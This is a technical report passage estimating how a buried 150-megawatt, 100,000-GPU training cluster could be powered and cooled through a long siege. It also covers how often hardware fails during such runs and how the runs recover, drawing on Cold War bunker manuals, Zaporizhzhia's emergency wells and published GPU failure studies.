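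Generating 150 megawatts from diesel for three years would take about 990 million liters, more than Red Hill could hold. Wind turbines and solar panels have to stand in the open, where an attacker can reach them. Nasser Hospital lost its solar system in the war and never got a replacement. Powering the reference site with solar would take more than ten square kilometers of panels, along with batteries for every night. Of Hall's four sources, only a reactor could run a cluster of this size for years, and Hall named no reactor that a customer could buy.

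With 110 million liters of diesel, about an eighth of what Red Hill held, the reference site could still start and finish one 120-day run without deliveries, provided that its air shafts stayed open and its mechanics kept up with engine maintenance. With the shafts closed, only the reactor would still run, and the reactor and the computers together would release 450 megawatts of heat inside the site.

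## Cooling: water and the disposal of heat

The reference site has to shed nearly all of its 150 megawatts as heat, day and night. That is 13 terajoules (trillion joules) a day, enough to bring 34,000 tonnes of cold water to the boil.

The power plant also gives off heat. A diesel engine turns about a third of its fuel energy into electricity, loses a third with the exhaust and passes a third to its cooling water, according to the U.S. Army's *Utilization of Nuclear Power Plants in Underground Installations* (1963), a manual for designers of buried bases. With such engines, the reference site's engine radiators would have to shed up to another 150 megawatts. Modern engines waste less, and they tolerate much hotter cooling water than chips do, so their radiators can be fairly small. The figures below cover only the 150 megawatts from the computers and their cooling equipment unless they mention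 the power plant.

### From the chip to the outside

Manufacturers sell H100 servers in air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions, and the estimates here assume liquid cooling. A cold plate, a copper block with very fine channels, sits on each GPU. Coolant running through the channels carries heat to a heat exchanger, a stack of thin metal plates that lets heat pass into the building's water without the two liquids mixing. The building's water then carries the heat to the heat sink. Cold plates catch most of a server's heat, and fans blow air carrying the rest through water-cooled coils.

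If the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius on its way through, the site needs a flow of

150,000 kW ÷ (4.19 kJ per kg per degree × 10 degrees) = 3,600 kg per second,

or an Olympic swimming pool every 12 minutes.

If coolant stops flowing, each chip heats only the metal and liquid touching it. For example, a cold plate with a kilogram of copper and a tenth of a liter of coolant would absorb about 800 joules per degree. A 0.7-kilowatt GPU would warm it by almost one degree a second, so a chip that started 40 degrees below its limit would reach it in about 45 seconds. A 1-kilowatt chip with the same cold plate would take about half a minute. Chips slow down and then switch off as they overheat, so the hardware usually survives, but the training run stops.

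A fault farther out leaves slightly more time. If the outer circuit stops but the pumps inside the building keep running, the coolant circulates and warms as a whole. With a liter of coolant per kilowatt, it warms by 14 degrees a minute. That is too fast for a site whose generators take a minute or two to start, so the pumps need battery power and the building needs a tank of cool water. About 1,100 cubic meters of water would absorb the full load for five minutes while warming by 10 degrees.

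### What the loop itself uses up

The coolant in the cold plates is usually purified water with about 25% propylene glycol, which prevents freezing and limits bacterial growth. Corrosion inhibitors form a protective film on the copper but are gradually used up, so technicians test the coolant and add more. Filters catch particles that would clog the cold plates. At a liter per kilowatt, the loops of the reference site hold 150 cubic meters, enough to fill five road tankers, so the operators could easily store a complete second filling along with years of filters.

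Cold War bunker engineers knew the same arrangement. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003), a reissue of a 1986 manual, describes computers cooled by distilled or demineralized water in closed loops. Some of these systems ran below atmospheric pressure so that a leak would draw air in instead of spraying water on the electronics.

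Moisture from fresh rock condenses on cold pipes and corrodes metal. When engineers converted one refrigerated underground space to ordinary use, dehumidifiers drew 1,600 tonnes of water out of the air over 630 days before the humidity settled at 40%, according to the Corps of Engineers. A government that plans to keep servers in a cavern therefore has to start drying it long before a siege.

### Evaporating water

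Most large cooling systems on land get rid of heat by evaporating water. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down through a stream of air. A small part of it evaporates and takes heat from the rest, which goes back to the building. Evaporating a kilogram of water at these temperatures absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so each kilowatt-hour of heat costs 1.5 liters. The reference site would evaporate

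3,600,000 kWh × 1.5 liters per kWh = 5.4 million liters a day.

In cool weather the air carries off part of the heat simply by warming up, and the towers then need less.

The site also has to replace water that doesn't evaporate. Minerals stay behind in the tower and would cover the heat exchangers with scale, so operators drain some of the water and refill with fresh. If they let the minerals build up to C times their original concentration, the towers need

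evaporation × C/(C − 1)

in fresh water. With C = 4, the reference site takes in 7.2 million liters a day and drains 1.8 million. Draining less saves water but requires more chemicals against scale. At a plausible dose of 100 grams for each cubic meter drained, the site would use 180 kilograms of scale inhibitor a day, less than a truckload in 100 days. It would also need biocide, because warm, wet towers breed algae and *Legionella* bacteria.

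Road deliveries could not supply the site's 7.2 million liters of water a day for long. They would take 240 tankers a day, compared with 30 for diesel, because the cooling towers use eight liters of water for every liter of fuel the generators burn. A 100-day stock would take up 720,000 cubic meters, about three-quarters of the capacity of the U.S. Navy's Red Hill fuel depot. A 1-gigawatt site would need 48 million liters a day.

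Few data centers evaporate so much, because most use towers or sprays only in warm weather. Amazon reported an average of 0.15 liters per kilowatt-hour for 2024, and Microsoft reported 0.30 for its 2024 financial year. At those rates the reference site would need only 0.5 to 1.1 million liters a day. But these are annual averages across many sites, and a site under siege in August would use far more. Some larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons (19 million liters) a day, according to the Modern War Institute. Fully evaporative cooling at C = 4 would use that much at a load of about 390 megawatts.

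### Cooling with air alone

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over finned tubes full of warm water, and the water stays inside. Once someone has filled the pipes, a site with dry coolers uses almost no water, so a siege cannot exhaust its supply. It needs a great deal of air instead. If the air warms by 15 degrees, 150 megawatts require

150,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kJ per m³ per degree × 15 degrees) = 8,300 cubic meters a second.

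That is about 40 times as much air as the site's diesel engines would take in. At ten meters a second, it would need an intake shaft 32 meters across and a slightly wider exhaust shaft. Dry coolers for a cluster of this size therefore have to stand in the open, with only water pipes leading down to the computers. The Corps of Engineers recommended that air pass through a radiator at 1,500 feet a minute (7.6 meters a second). At that speed, the coolers would need about 1,100 square meters of finned surface facing the airflow.

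Running fans at lower speed saves fuel. By the Corps' figures, a fan at half speed provides at least half the cooling for a fifth of the power. A site with twice as many coolers as it needs could run them all at half speed and cut fan power by more than half.

Air cooling also depends on the weather, because a dry cooler cannot make water colder than the air around it. Nvidia designs its newer racks to accept water at up to 45 °C, which dry coolers can provide in most climates all year. On a summer afternoon in the Gulf, they may not keep the water that cool, and operators would have to spray the coolers with water, run refrigeration machines or slow down the chips. Dust also coats the fins. The Corps planned equipment to wash radiators in underground vaults and pump out the dirt.

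Putting the whole cooling system underground is possible but takes a lot of power. In the early 1960s, the National Academy of Sciences compared power plants for a hardened radar that would guide antimissile interceptors. According to the U.S. Army's summary of the study, blowing air through an underground cooling tower would take about a fifth of a nuclear plant's energy, twice the share for a conventional steam plant. The Academy preferred a reactor where water was plentiful, because a reactor needed neither air nor an exhaust, and diesel engines where only air cooling was possible.

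### Fjords, lakes and the sea

A site can release 150 megawatts of heat into a river, lake or sea without using up the water. Pumps bring in cold water, a heat exchanger warms it by perhaps 10 degrees, and it flows back. The reference site would need 3.6 cubic meters a second, which a pipe about 1.5 meters wide can carry.

Several data centers inside mountains are cooled with seawater. Green Mountain runs one in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger, Norway, and draws water at about 8 °C from deep in the neighboring fjord. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in an old olivine mine beside another Norwegian fjord, has housed Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer, since 2025. At both sites, fjord water cools a closed freshwater loop through heat exchangers, which keeps salt out of the building. Seawater corrodes ordinary steel and brings in mussels and seaweed, so operators need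 resistant metals such as titanium and have to clean the intakes.

Cooling with natural water also saves electricity. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-class GPUs under the sea. It puts the cluster's power at the same 150 megawatts and finds no serious obstacle to cooling it. In a Microsoft test with a sealed capsule on the seabed, cooling took 3% of the power, compared with a historical 25 to 40% in air-cooled buildings on land.

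An underground lake can absorb less heat than a fjord unless fresh water keeps flowing through it. Iron Mountain uses an underground lake to cool a data center in a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania. The mine stays at 53 to 55 °F (12 to 13 °C), according to *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026). This is convenient for a few megawatts of servers, but the heat of the reference site would warm a closed lake of a million cubic meters by about 3 degrees a day, or 30 degrees in ten days.

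### Zaporizhzhia's wells after the dam burst

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant drew its cooling water from a reservoir behind the Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro river. The dam burst on 6 June 2023, during the war, and the plant had to find another source. The IAEA reported that the water level fell from nearly 17 meters to 11.62 meters in almost four days and was still falling by about five centimeters an hour.

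The plant had other water on site, in a large cooling pond and in the discharge channel of a neighboring thermal power station. The operators protected these stocks and started drilling for groundwater. About ten weeks after the breach, the first new well was supplying around 20 cubic meters an hour, and the plant planned 10 to 12 more wells, according to the IAEA. The pond was dropping by about a centimeter a day, and the IAEA judged that the site had enough water for many months (World Nuclear News' *Groundwater extraction begins at Zaporizhzhia*).

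Just over three months after the breach, nine wells were pumping about 200 cubic meters an hour, most of what the six shut-down reactors needed. The rest came from the drainage system and the plant's water treatment works, according to Modern Power Systems' *Cooling system at Zaporizhzhya stabilised but attacks in the area continue*. The plant planned an eleventh well after the tenth to reach about 250 cubic meters an hour, which the IAEA said would keep the reactors and spent fuel cool as long as the reactors stayed off.

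The wells feed 12 sprinkler ponds, where the water is sprayed and cools by evaporation. Evaporation rises in hot weather. In August 2025 Grossi warned that cooling water was becoming harder to supply (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, *Increasing Challenges in Reactor Cooling Water Supply at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*, 2025). The following month an IAEA team found all 12 ponds full (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025), but the agency still listed cooling water among the plant's most challenging problems.

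The Zaporizhzhia plant's wells yield almost as much water as the reference site would need. The site would use 7.2 million liters a day, or 300 cubic meters an hour, which 13 to 15 such wells could supply. Their pumps would need perhaps a tenth of a megawatt. A site that started drilling only after losing its water would need about 500,000 cubic meters in storage to run its towers for ten weeks, the time Zaporizhzhia needed for its first well. Drilling wells in peacetime is much cheaper than storing that much water. The Corps of Engineers advised designers to choose protected wells over storage tanks wherever the ground could supply enough water, and to draw on two or more separate aquifers. Wells would supply a site without deliveries for as long as the aquifers lasted, but its towers would still need open air.

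### Sealed in with the heat

Water is the simplest heat sink for a fully sealed site. Each kilogram takes up 4.19 kilojoules per degree, so warming it by 30 degrees, for example from 10 to 40 °C, absorbs 126 kilojoules. The reference site would need

13 TJ ÷ 126 kJ per kg ≈ 100,000 tonnes of water a day.

A day's water would fill 170 meters of a tunnel 20 meters wide and 30 meters high, and a hundred days' water 17 kilometers.

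Ice absorbs more heat than the same mass of water, because melting a kilogram takes 334 kilojoules before the meltwater starts to warm. Melting ice and warming the meltwater to 30 °C absorbs 460 kilojoules per kilogram, so the site would need about 28,000 tonnes a day, enough to fill 50 meters of the same tunnel. Freezing one day's supply from water at 10 °C would take roughly a quarter of the electricity that the site uses in a day.

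| Heat sink | Needed per day at 150 MW | Needed for 100 days | What has to stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 7,200 m³ of fresh water | 720,000 m³ | Air, and a water source or store |
| Dry coolers | Almost no water | Almost no water | Air, at 8,300 m³ a second |
| Fjord, lake or sea | 310,000 m³ passing through | No stock | Intake and outlet pipes |
| Stored water, warmed by 30 degrees | 100,000 m³ | 10 million m³ | Nothing |
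| Stored ice, melted and warmed to 30 °C | 31,000 m³ | 3.1 million m³ | Nothing |

The 1963 Army manual listed ice as the better heat sink by volume but warned that no reliable method existed for spreading manufactured ice through a large reservoir. Ice tipped in at one end floats, packs together and jams. By 1986 the Corps had settled on a screw conveyor that ran the length of the reservoir just above the water, filling one section to the floor before pushing ice on to the next. It recommended pieces about an inch across, because flakes clumped into slush that would not move. In one worked example, a reservoir of water at 50 °F (10 °C) lasted 289 hours, the same reservoir chilled to freezing lasted 390, and one with 40% ice lasted 631.

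The Corps also suggested using stored diesel as an extra heat sink. A gallon of diesel absorbs less than half as much heat as a gallon of water, and for safety it should not get hotter than about 90 to 100 °F (32 to 38 °C). The 90,000 cubic meters that the reference site would store as a 100-day fuel supply could absorb the site's heat for about seven hours.

### Why rock absorbs heat so slowly

A mountain can store a large amount of heat, but getting the heat into the rock is difficult. A cube of granite 270 meters on a side could hold 100 days of the reference site's heat while warming by 30 degrees. However, rock conducts heat poorly, so the layer next to a tunnel warms quickly and then slows the flow of heat to the colder rock behind it.

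For a flat wall that takes in a steady q watts per square meter, the surface warms by ΔT after a time t, and the two are related by

q = (k × ΔT / 2) × √(π / (α × t)),

where k is the rock's thermal conductivity and α its diffusivity, a measure of how fast warmth spreads through it. For granite, k is about 3 watts per meter per degree and α about 1.4 square millimeters a second. If the surface may warm by 30 degrees, each square meter can absorb 230 watts for one day, 73 watts for ten days or 23 watts for 100. For 100 days, then, the reference site would need 6.5 square kilometers of tunnel wall, or 65 kilometers of the large tunnel described above. A curved wall does somewhat better than a flat one because the heat spreads out, but not by enough to change the picture.

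The U.S. Navy examined the same effect in soil. *An Earth Heat Sink Concept for Underground Power Sources* (Garg, 1973) gives the example of a large buried plate held 35 °F (19 °C) above the surrounding soil. The plate loses 63 watts per square meter after an hour, 16 after 16 hours and about 1 after 150 days. Heat doesn't travel far in that time. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers advised designers to count only about 10 feet (3 meters) of rock around a chamber when calculating the heat needed to warm it up.

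Garg nevertheless thought that buried pipes might suit small power plants. A 300-kilowatt diesel generator in a sealed installation gives off about a megawatt of heat and would need 16 to 20 kilometers of buried steam pipe, depending on whether it ran for one, two or three weeks. Select soil would roughly halve that length. The reference site gives off about 150 times as much heat, so it would need at least 1,200 kilometers of pipe even in select soil. The actual length would be greater because the site's coolant would be far cooler than the 100 °C steam in Garg's pipes.

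Heated rock can also fall. *Field Test of a Steam Condenser Heat Sink Concept* (Quinn, Aamot and Greenberg, 1974) describes an Army experiment 2,250 feet below the surface in an iron ore mine at Mineville, New York. In 1968 a team sealed a 300-foot (91-meter) stretch of tunnel, fed in steam from a 296-kilowatt electric boiler and let it condense on the walls. Soldiers monitored the test around the clock for 38 days. The team had looked for a stable roof and fixed 29 bolts into the loose parts, but rock fell anyway. The rubble slowed the rise in temperature, and the comparison with theory was valid only for the first few days. Absorbing 150 megawatts at the same rate per meter would take 46 kilometers of such tunnel.

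Water in the tunnel helps by absorbing heat, and the walls absorb a little more. The National Bureau of Standards' *Some Observations on the Use of Underground Reservoirs as Heat Sinks* (1972) calculated the effect for an existing Army reservoir of 1.5 million gallons (5,700 cubic meters). The reservoir would absorb 1.8 megawatts of heat for 121 hours before its temperature rose by the permitted 50 °F (28 °C), and the rock accounted for only 16 of those hours. A test on the reservoir closely matched the calculation.

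A sealed site can absorb somewhat more heat in total if it runs at lower power, because the surrounding rock takes up heat slowly. Producing heat at half the rate for twice as long gives the same total, but more of it soaks into the walls. The gain would be modest, since rock contributed only about an eighth of the endurance in the Bureau's example.

### How long Cold War designers planned to stay sealed

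Designers of buried command posts and missile sites expected the sites to be fully sealed for a short time and then reopened. In peacetime, cooling towers on the surface would handle the heat. When an attack was close, the crew would switch to a protected reservoir, which they had to keep cold at all times because chilling it took longer than most warnings would last. The Corps of Engineers estimated that the attack itself could last from minutes to days. Once it was over, the crew would flush dust out of the towers with stored water, filter out particles larger than 2 micrometers and restart the towers.

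| Design | Heat | Time | Time for the reference site to give off the same heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, Corps of Engineers | 0.6 MW | 10 days | 56 minutes |
| Army reservoir, National Bureau of Standards | 1.8 MW | 5 days | 85 minutes |
| Buried pipes, Garg | 1 MW | 1 to 3 weeks | 1.1 to 3.4 hours |

The Bureau of Standards thought 21 days was probably considerably more than anyone would require of an emergency reservoir, and Garg doubted that designers would plan for much more than three weeks. A training run of 90 to 120 days lasts at least four times as long and gives off about a hundred times as much heat per hour.

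Planners considered longer isolation where they had a reactor. The U.S. Army's 1963 manual cites a feasibility study for the Alternate Joint Communications Center, a wartime command post inside a mountain near Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The study found that nuclear plants there could run cut off from the outside for at least a year. Because the site was short of water, the study recommended running the turbines without condensing their steam. This cut the water requirement from 3,500 gallons a minute to 150 but lowered the plant's efficiency to 17%. The saving is so large because water that boils away carries off about 20 times as much heat as water that warms by 30 degrees. But a site that vents the steam is no longer fully sealed. Chips also run too cool to boil water at normal pressure, so the method would work for the reactor's waste heat but not directly for the chips' heat.

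The manual called the heat sink the major problem of a hardened nuclear plant, and the problem is much larger for an AI cluster. If the reference site had caverns as big as the Red Hill depot (950,000 cubic meters) and filled them with cold water, they could absorb the computers' heat for nine days. A sealed site would also need its reactor inside the boundary, and the resulting 450 megawatts of heat would warm the water by 30 degrees in three days. If the operators managed to fill the caverns with solid ice, the sealed site would last ten days.

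## What fails during a run and how the run recovers

Even with steady power and cool water, a training run at the reference site would stop dozens of times a day, because something is always failing among its 100,000 GPUs and their cables. Most of these interruptions end with a restart, but a smaller number leave a dead part that a technician has to replace. An interruption wastes computing time and the fuel and food that the site consumes meanwhile, while replacing a dead part uses up a spare that a besieged site cannot restock. Operators mostly publish counts of interruptions, and anyone who mistakes these for replacement rates will expect a cluster to lose hardware several times faster than it does.

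### Restart, reset or replace

Nvidia's driver gives each GPU fault a number called an XID code. *From Detection to Recovery*, the study of a 504-GPU cluster, groups these codes by the repair they need. If a program has tried to read an invalid memory address, restarting the program is enough. If a link between GPUs has failed, or the small processor that manages the GPU has stopped responding, the operators reset the GPU. If the server can no longer reach the GPU over its internal connections, they reboot the server. In most of these cases the same GPU can be used again.

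Memory can fail more gradually. A modern GPU has spare rows of memory and switches to one when a row goes bad. The GPU needs replacing once a single section of memory has used eight spares on errors the chip could not correct. Errors the chip does correct can also be a warning. One GPU in the cluster switched out 254 rows in 55 days, more than 200 of them within about a week. The chip had corrected all the errors, so the driver logged no fault. Then the server stopped detecting the GPU, and technicians replaced it.

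### How often large runs stop

The best-known record comes from Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Its training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about eight a day, on up to 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35, according to *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an online compilation of field studies. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and the run still spent over 90% of its time on effective training.

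Meta has since published figures for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, count 678 interruptions, or 2.3 a day for every 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. Faulty GPU computation, once the top cause, fell to fourth place after Meta's engineers tackled specific faults and removed misbehaving GPUs quickly. Memory faults now cause the most interruptions (155), ahead of faults in devices on the server's internal bus (122).

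Multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours between interruptions gives GPU-hours per interruption, which can be compared across clusters of different sizes. Dividing that figure by 100,000 gives the number of hours a cluster of 100,000 similar GPUs would run between interruptions.

| Cluster | Size | Record | GPU-hours per interruption | At 100,000 GPUs, one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, a cloud company | 3,000 GPUs | One every 33 hours on average | 99,000 | 59 minutes |
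| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 | 50 minutes |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| Lablup, 504-GPU cluster | 480 GPUs in use | 23 in 1,294 hours | 27,000 | 16 minutes |
| Microsoft, newly installed chips | Over 1,600 accelerators | 5.5 a day | 7,000 | 4 minutes |

The rates differ about fourteenfold, partly because operators count different things. Lablup's 23 cases include sessions that operators ended themselves. Microsoft's figure, from *SIGMA* (2025), covers the first months of a new type of accelerator, before Microsoft's engineers had learned to recognize the faults.

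Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes. That is nearly three times as often as the rate on 32,000 GPUs would suggest, and Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference. A cluster of that size spans several buildings, so its network is longer and more complicated, and much of its hardware may have been new. The calculations here use the Llama 3 rate of one interruption every 30 minutes.

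In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues studied individual GPUs rather than whole training runs. They followed 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) and 608 H100s on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, for up to two and a half years. According to the compilation, the H100s had an uncorrectable memory error every 89,000 GPU-hours, about three times as often as the A100s, although the chips' own repair mechanisms dealt with 92% of them. Other hardware faults almost disappeared on the H100s. The GPU's management processor failed 3,857 times in 895 days on the A100s and three times in 146 days on the H100s. The record for the H100s is short, however, and their memory may get worse with age.

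### Why failures multiply with size

Suppose that one part lasts M hours on average and that it is equally likely to fail in any hour. Its chance of failing in a given hour is then 1/M. A cluster with N such parts has N/M failures an hour on average, so the first one comes after about

M/N hours.

Take 100,000 network links, one for each GPU, that last five years each. Five years is 43,800 hours, and

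43,800 hours ÷ 100,000 = 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes.

*MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate to show why training software has to allow for faults. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−tN/M), which here is about 10% for one hour and one in 85 million for an eight-hour shift. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in saying that a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a daily failure among 10,000 GPUs.

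Five years is a pessimistic estimate of a link's life. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites a failure rate from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, of 0.057% a month for links between servers and switches, which implies a mean life of about 146 years. With 100,000 such links, one would fail roughly every 13 hours. But five years is about right for the mean time between failures of any kind around one GPU, including those in its memory, server, software and cables. The Llama 3 rate of one failure per 51,000 GPU-hours is equivalent to one every 5.8 years for each GPU.

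The formula assumes that parts fail independently and are equally reliable, neither of which is quite true. A power fault can take down a whole row of servers but stops the run only once, and a few bad servers can account for a large share of the failures. A cluster can therefore do better than M/N if its operators find and remove the worst machines.

### Links that flap

A network link flaps when it drops out and comes back, often within seconds. An overheating transceiver or dust on the end of a fiber can cause this. A flap doesn't require a replacement part, but in an ordinary network it can break the connection between two servers and stop the run.

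Flaps are much more common than dead transceivers. An industry projection that Borrill reproduces assumes that a transceiver runs for 300,000 hours before its first flap but 10 million hours before it fails for good. It also assumes about five transceivers per GPU, which would give the reference site 500,000. Together they would produce a flap every 36 minutes and a dead transceiver every 20 hours. Borrill did not check the projection, and real rates vary widely. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) assumes ten flaps a minute in a simulated cluster of about 64,000 GPUs. Nvidia took this worst case from real clusters, which reached such rates only a small fraction of the time.

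A link flap slows communication much more when the network takes longer to adapt. In a simulation with 256,000 nodes, a flap on a server's own link lengthened the GPUs' joint communication by 53% if the network adapted in 0.1 seconds and by 260% if it took 0.3 seconds. Alibaba attributes 15.8% of its training failures to the network, 9.1% to network cards and 6.7% to optical parts, according to *SHIFT* (2025). Microsoft's Azure attributes 8.3% of failures to the network in one type of cluster.

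OpenAI, Microsoft and several chipmakers have changed the network so that most link flaps no longer matter. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits each transfer into packets and sends them over 128 to 256 paths at once. If a packet is lost, the sending network card stops using that path within tens of microseconds and resends the packet over another. It keeps testing the abandoned path and returns to it once the tests succeed.

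The method has worked in production. During a run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver dropped four links in quick succession. Throughput fell by about a quarter for a minute and then recovered without the run stopping. During another run, on 75,000 GPUs, four central switches had to restart. In the case Araujo and colleagues describe in detail, throughput dipped briefly when the switch failed and did not change when it restarted. The remaining weak point is that all of a network card's links run through a single transceiver. If that transceiver flaps, the card loses every connection at once and the run stops, though Araujo and colleagues call such events rare.

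This design would give a besieged site more spare staff time as well as more computing time. OpenAI now leaves flapping links between switches in service and repairs them at low priority. It also found that technicians repairing one link often disturb neighboring links, so making fewer repairs reduces new faults.

### How many parts die in a year

The annual replacement rate is harder to find than the rate of interruptions, because operators rarely publish it. The usual estimate starts from the 148 interruptions that Meta blamed on faulty GPUs during the Llama 3 run:

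148 ÷ 16,384 GPUs × 365 ÷ 54 days = 6.1% a year.

This treats all 148 as dead chips. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* argues that many were not, since Meta's software handled nearly all of the interruptions without human help. It estimates an annual failure rate of 2.5 to 6%, with a central estimate of 4%. The central estimate assumes that about half of the interruptions attributed to GPUs led to a replacement, and the lower end rests largely on judgment.

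Two other records support a figure in the lower half of the range. Within 146 days, eight of Delta's 608 H100s had memory faults that their spare rows could no longer repair, which is 3.3% a year for that one kind of damage. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 205 of the 678 interruptions counted came from GPU memory or faulty GPU computation. At Meta's stated rate, 678 interruptions would have taken about 74 days, so even if all 205 had required a new GPU, the annual replacement rate would be only about 3.2%.

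The true rate could still be above 6%. A GPU can fail without stopping the run, for example while it sits in reserve, and the 6.1% excludes the 72 memory interruptions of the Llama 3 run, which would raise it to 9%. Heavy use also seems to raise the rate. Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often in one of its two older research clusters as in the other, probably because of the work they did. At 2.5 to 6%, the reference site would lose 2,500 to 6,000 GPUs a year, or 7 to 16 a day, and between 800 and 2,000 during a 120-day run. If a site were interrupted every half hour, it would have 48 interruptions a day, or three to seven for each GPU it had to replace.

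Switches and transceivers die too. At Alibaba's rate of 0.051% a month, a network of about 5,000 switches would lose 30 a year. The transceiver estimate is less certain. The industry projection gives about 440 dead ones a year among 500,000, but Alibaba's rate of dead links would give 1,700 if every dead link were due to one of the two transceivers at its ends.

| Part | Number at the reference site | Annual replacement rate | Replacements a year |
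|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 100,000 | 2.5 to 6% | 2,500 to 6,000 |
| Optical transceiver | About 500,000 | 0.1 to 0.3% | 440 to 1,700 |
| Network switch | About 5,000 | 0.6% | About 30 |

*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an IBM figure that 2 to 5% of servers have a hardware failure each month. At the reference site, that would be 250 to 625 of the 12,500 servers. With eight GPUs per server, an annual GPU replacement rate of 2.5 to 6% would affect 1.7 to 4% of servers a month, so the two estimates are roughly compatible. IBM's figure also covers other parts, and some of the failures may not have required a replacement.

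Newer systems are less well documented. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack through a panel of copper cables at the back. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that this panel was still unreliable after long acceptance tests and that the tools for finding its faults were poor. At the time, nobody had completed a large training run on these racks. OpenAI has since used them for its 50,000-GPU run, so the early problems did not prevent training at scale, but the panels' replacement rate is not public. In the 504-GPU cluster, which has Blackwell chips in ordinary eight-GPU servers, the links between GPUs caused five of 17 recorded failures, more than any other identified cause. The *Beam Model Technical Report* attributes most such faults to the switch chips between the GPUs.

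Even less is known about coolant leaks, since operators do not seem to have published any counts. The cooling system caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's list, but the list does not separate leaks from failed fans or pumps. A leak can also damage several expensive parts at once, so even a few leaks could use up many spares.

### New, old and repeatedly failing machines

Electronic parts fail most often when they are new, because manufacturing defects and loose connections show up in the first weeks. The failure rate then drops and stays low for years until wear raises it again. The M/N formula applies only to that long middle period.

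Hardware can fail often when a cluster is new. Microsoft tested a new set of more than 24,000 A100s over 90 days and found that about 10% of the servers had broken down or ran too slowly, according to the compilation. On the newer accelerators described in *SIGMA*, the median time between failures for jobs on more than 1,440 chips was 2.67 hours, and many jobs failed in their first 5 to 20 minutes, before computation began. Microsoft responded by testing every server before giving it to a job. Four months after the cluster opened, a job on 2,048 chips ran for more than 79 hours without interruption. A government that finished its bunker shortly before a siege would have to get through this period without being able to return defective servers to the manufacturer.

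Old age is less of a threat to a four-month run. Azure kept one generation of GPUs in service from 2014 to 2023, and Google has run some of its own AI chips at full load for seven or eight years. An unnamed Alphabet engineer gave a much shorter life of one to three years under heavy AI workloads, but the analysts who reported the claim could not confirm it. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a type of GPU from 2018, and ran trained models on it for a year. They stress-tested the GPUs first, rejected the weak ones and installed 10% more than they needed. Running a trained model is easier on a cluster than training one, because a dead GPU stops only part of the work.

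A few servers also fail repeatedly but pass every standard test. In one of Meta's research clusters, 1.2% of the servers were involved in 13% of the daily jobs. GPUs were the root cause in 28% of these machines and ordinary memory modules in 21%. In the 504-GPU cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of the times a server was absent from a large job. Operators had often excluded those three because they suspected them of being slow, so the figure reflects the operators' opinions as well as defects.

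Operators of a besieged cluster can take such servers out of the run without using any spare parts. If the reference site resembled Meta's cluster, it would have about 150 of them. Removing them would reduce computing power by 1.2%, but it would cut the number of interruptions by a considerably larger percentage and free the servers' healthy parts for use as spares.

### From failure to restart

A run can't restart until a person or a program detects the failure. A crash is easy to detect, but often the run hangs instead, because 99,999 GPUs are waiting for one that has stopped responding. On Microsoft's new chips, jobs sometimes hung for more than half an hour before the communication software timed out. In Beam's cluster, a bug kept network card failures from being reported to the training program, so they appeared only as hangs.

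Meta's solution is a program that collects a record of every GPU's communication every 5 to 20 seconds. If the run hangs, the program works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the GPU that isn't waiting for another. Meta tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of them.

Slow parts are harder to find than failed ones. Ferrero and colleagues cite a study in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Borrill describes a fault in which the connection between a GPU and its server drops to about one-thirteenth of its normal speed without an error message. The cluster then trains at the speed of its slowest part, and the run doesn't restart because no part has stopped working.

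Bringing in a healthy server also takes time. Without a reserve, the scheduling system has to release all the servers and assign them again, which can take up to five minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Most large operators therefore keep warm standbys, servers that are already running and tested. On Delta, the researchers estimated that a job on 608 H100s would need 5% extra GPUs to be available 99.9% of the time if each recovery took 2.2 hours, but only 2% if it took five minutes. The size of the reserve thus depends on recovery time as well as the failure rate.

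All the GPUs then reconnect, load the last checkpoint and start again. Salpekar and colleagues measured each stage. Reconnecting takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step can take several minutes, against 20 seconds for an ordinary one, because the software has to prepare data and compile code. The whole process takes up to ten minutes at 100,000 GPUs, even after much work to shorten it. Loading was slower in the 504-GPU cluster, taking a median of 31 minutes, although the storage system was running at only about a fifth of its maximum speed. Faster network cables would have made little difference.

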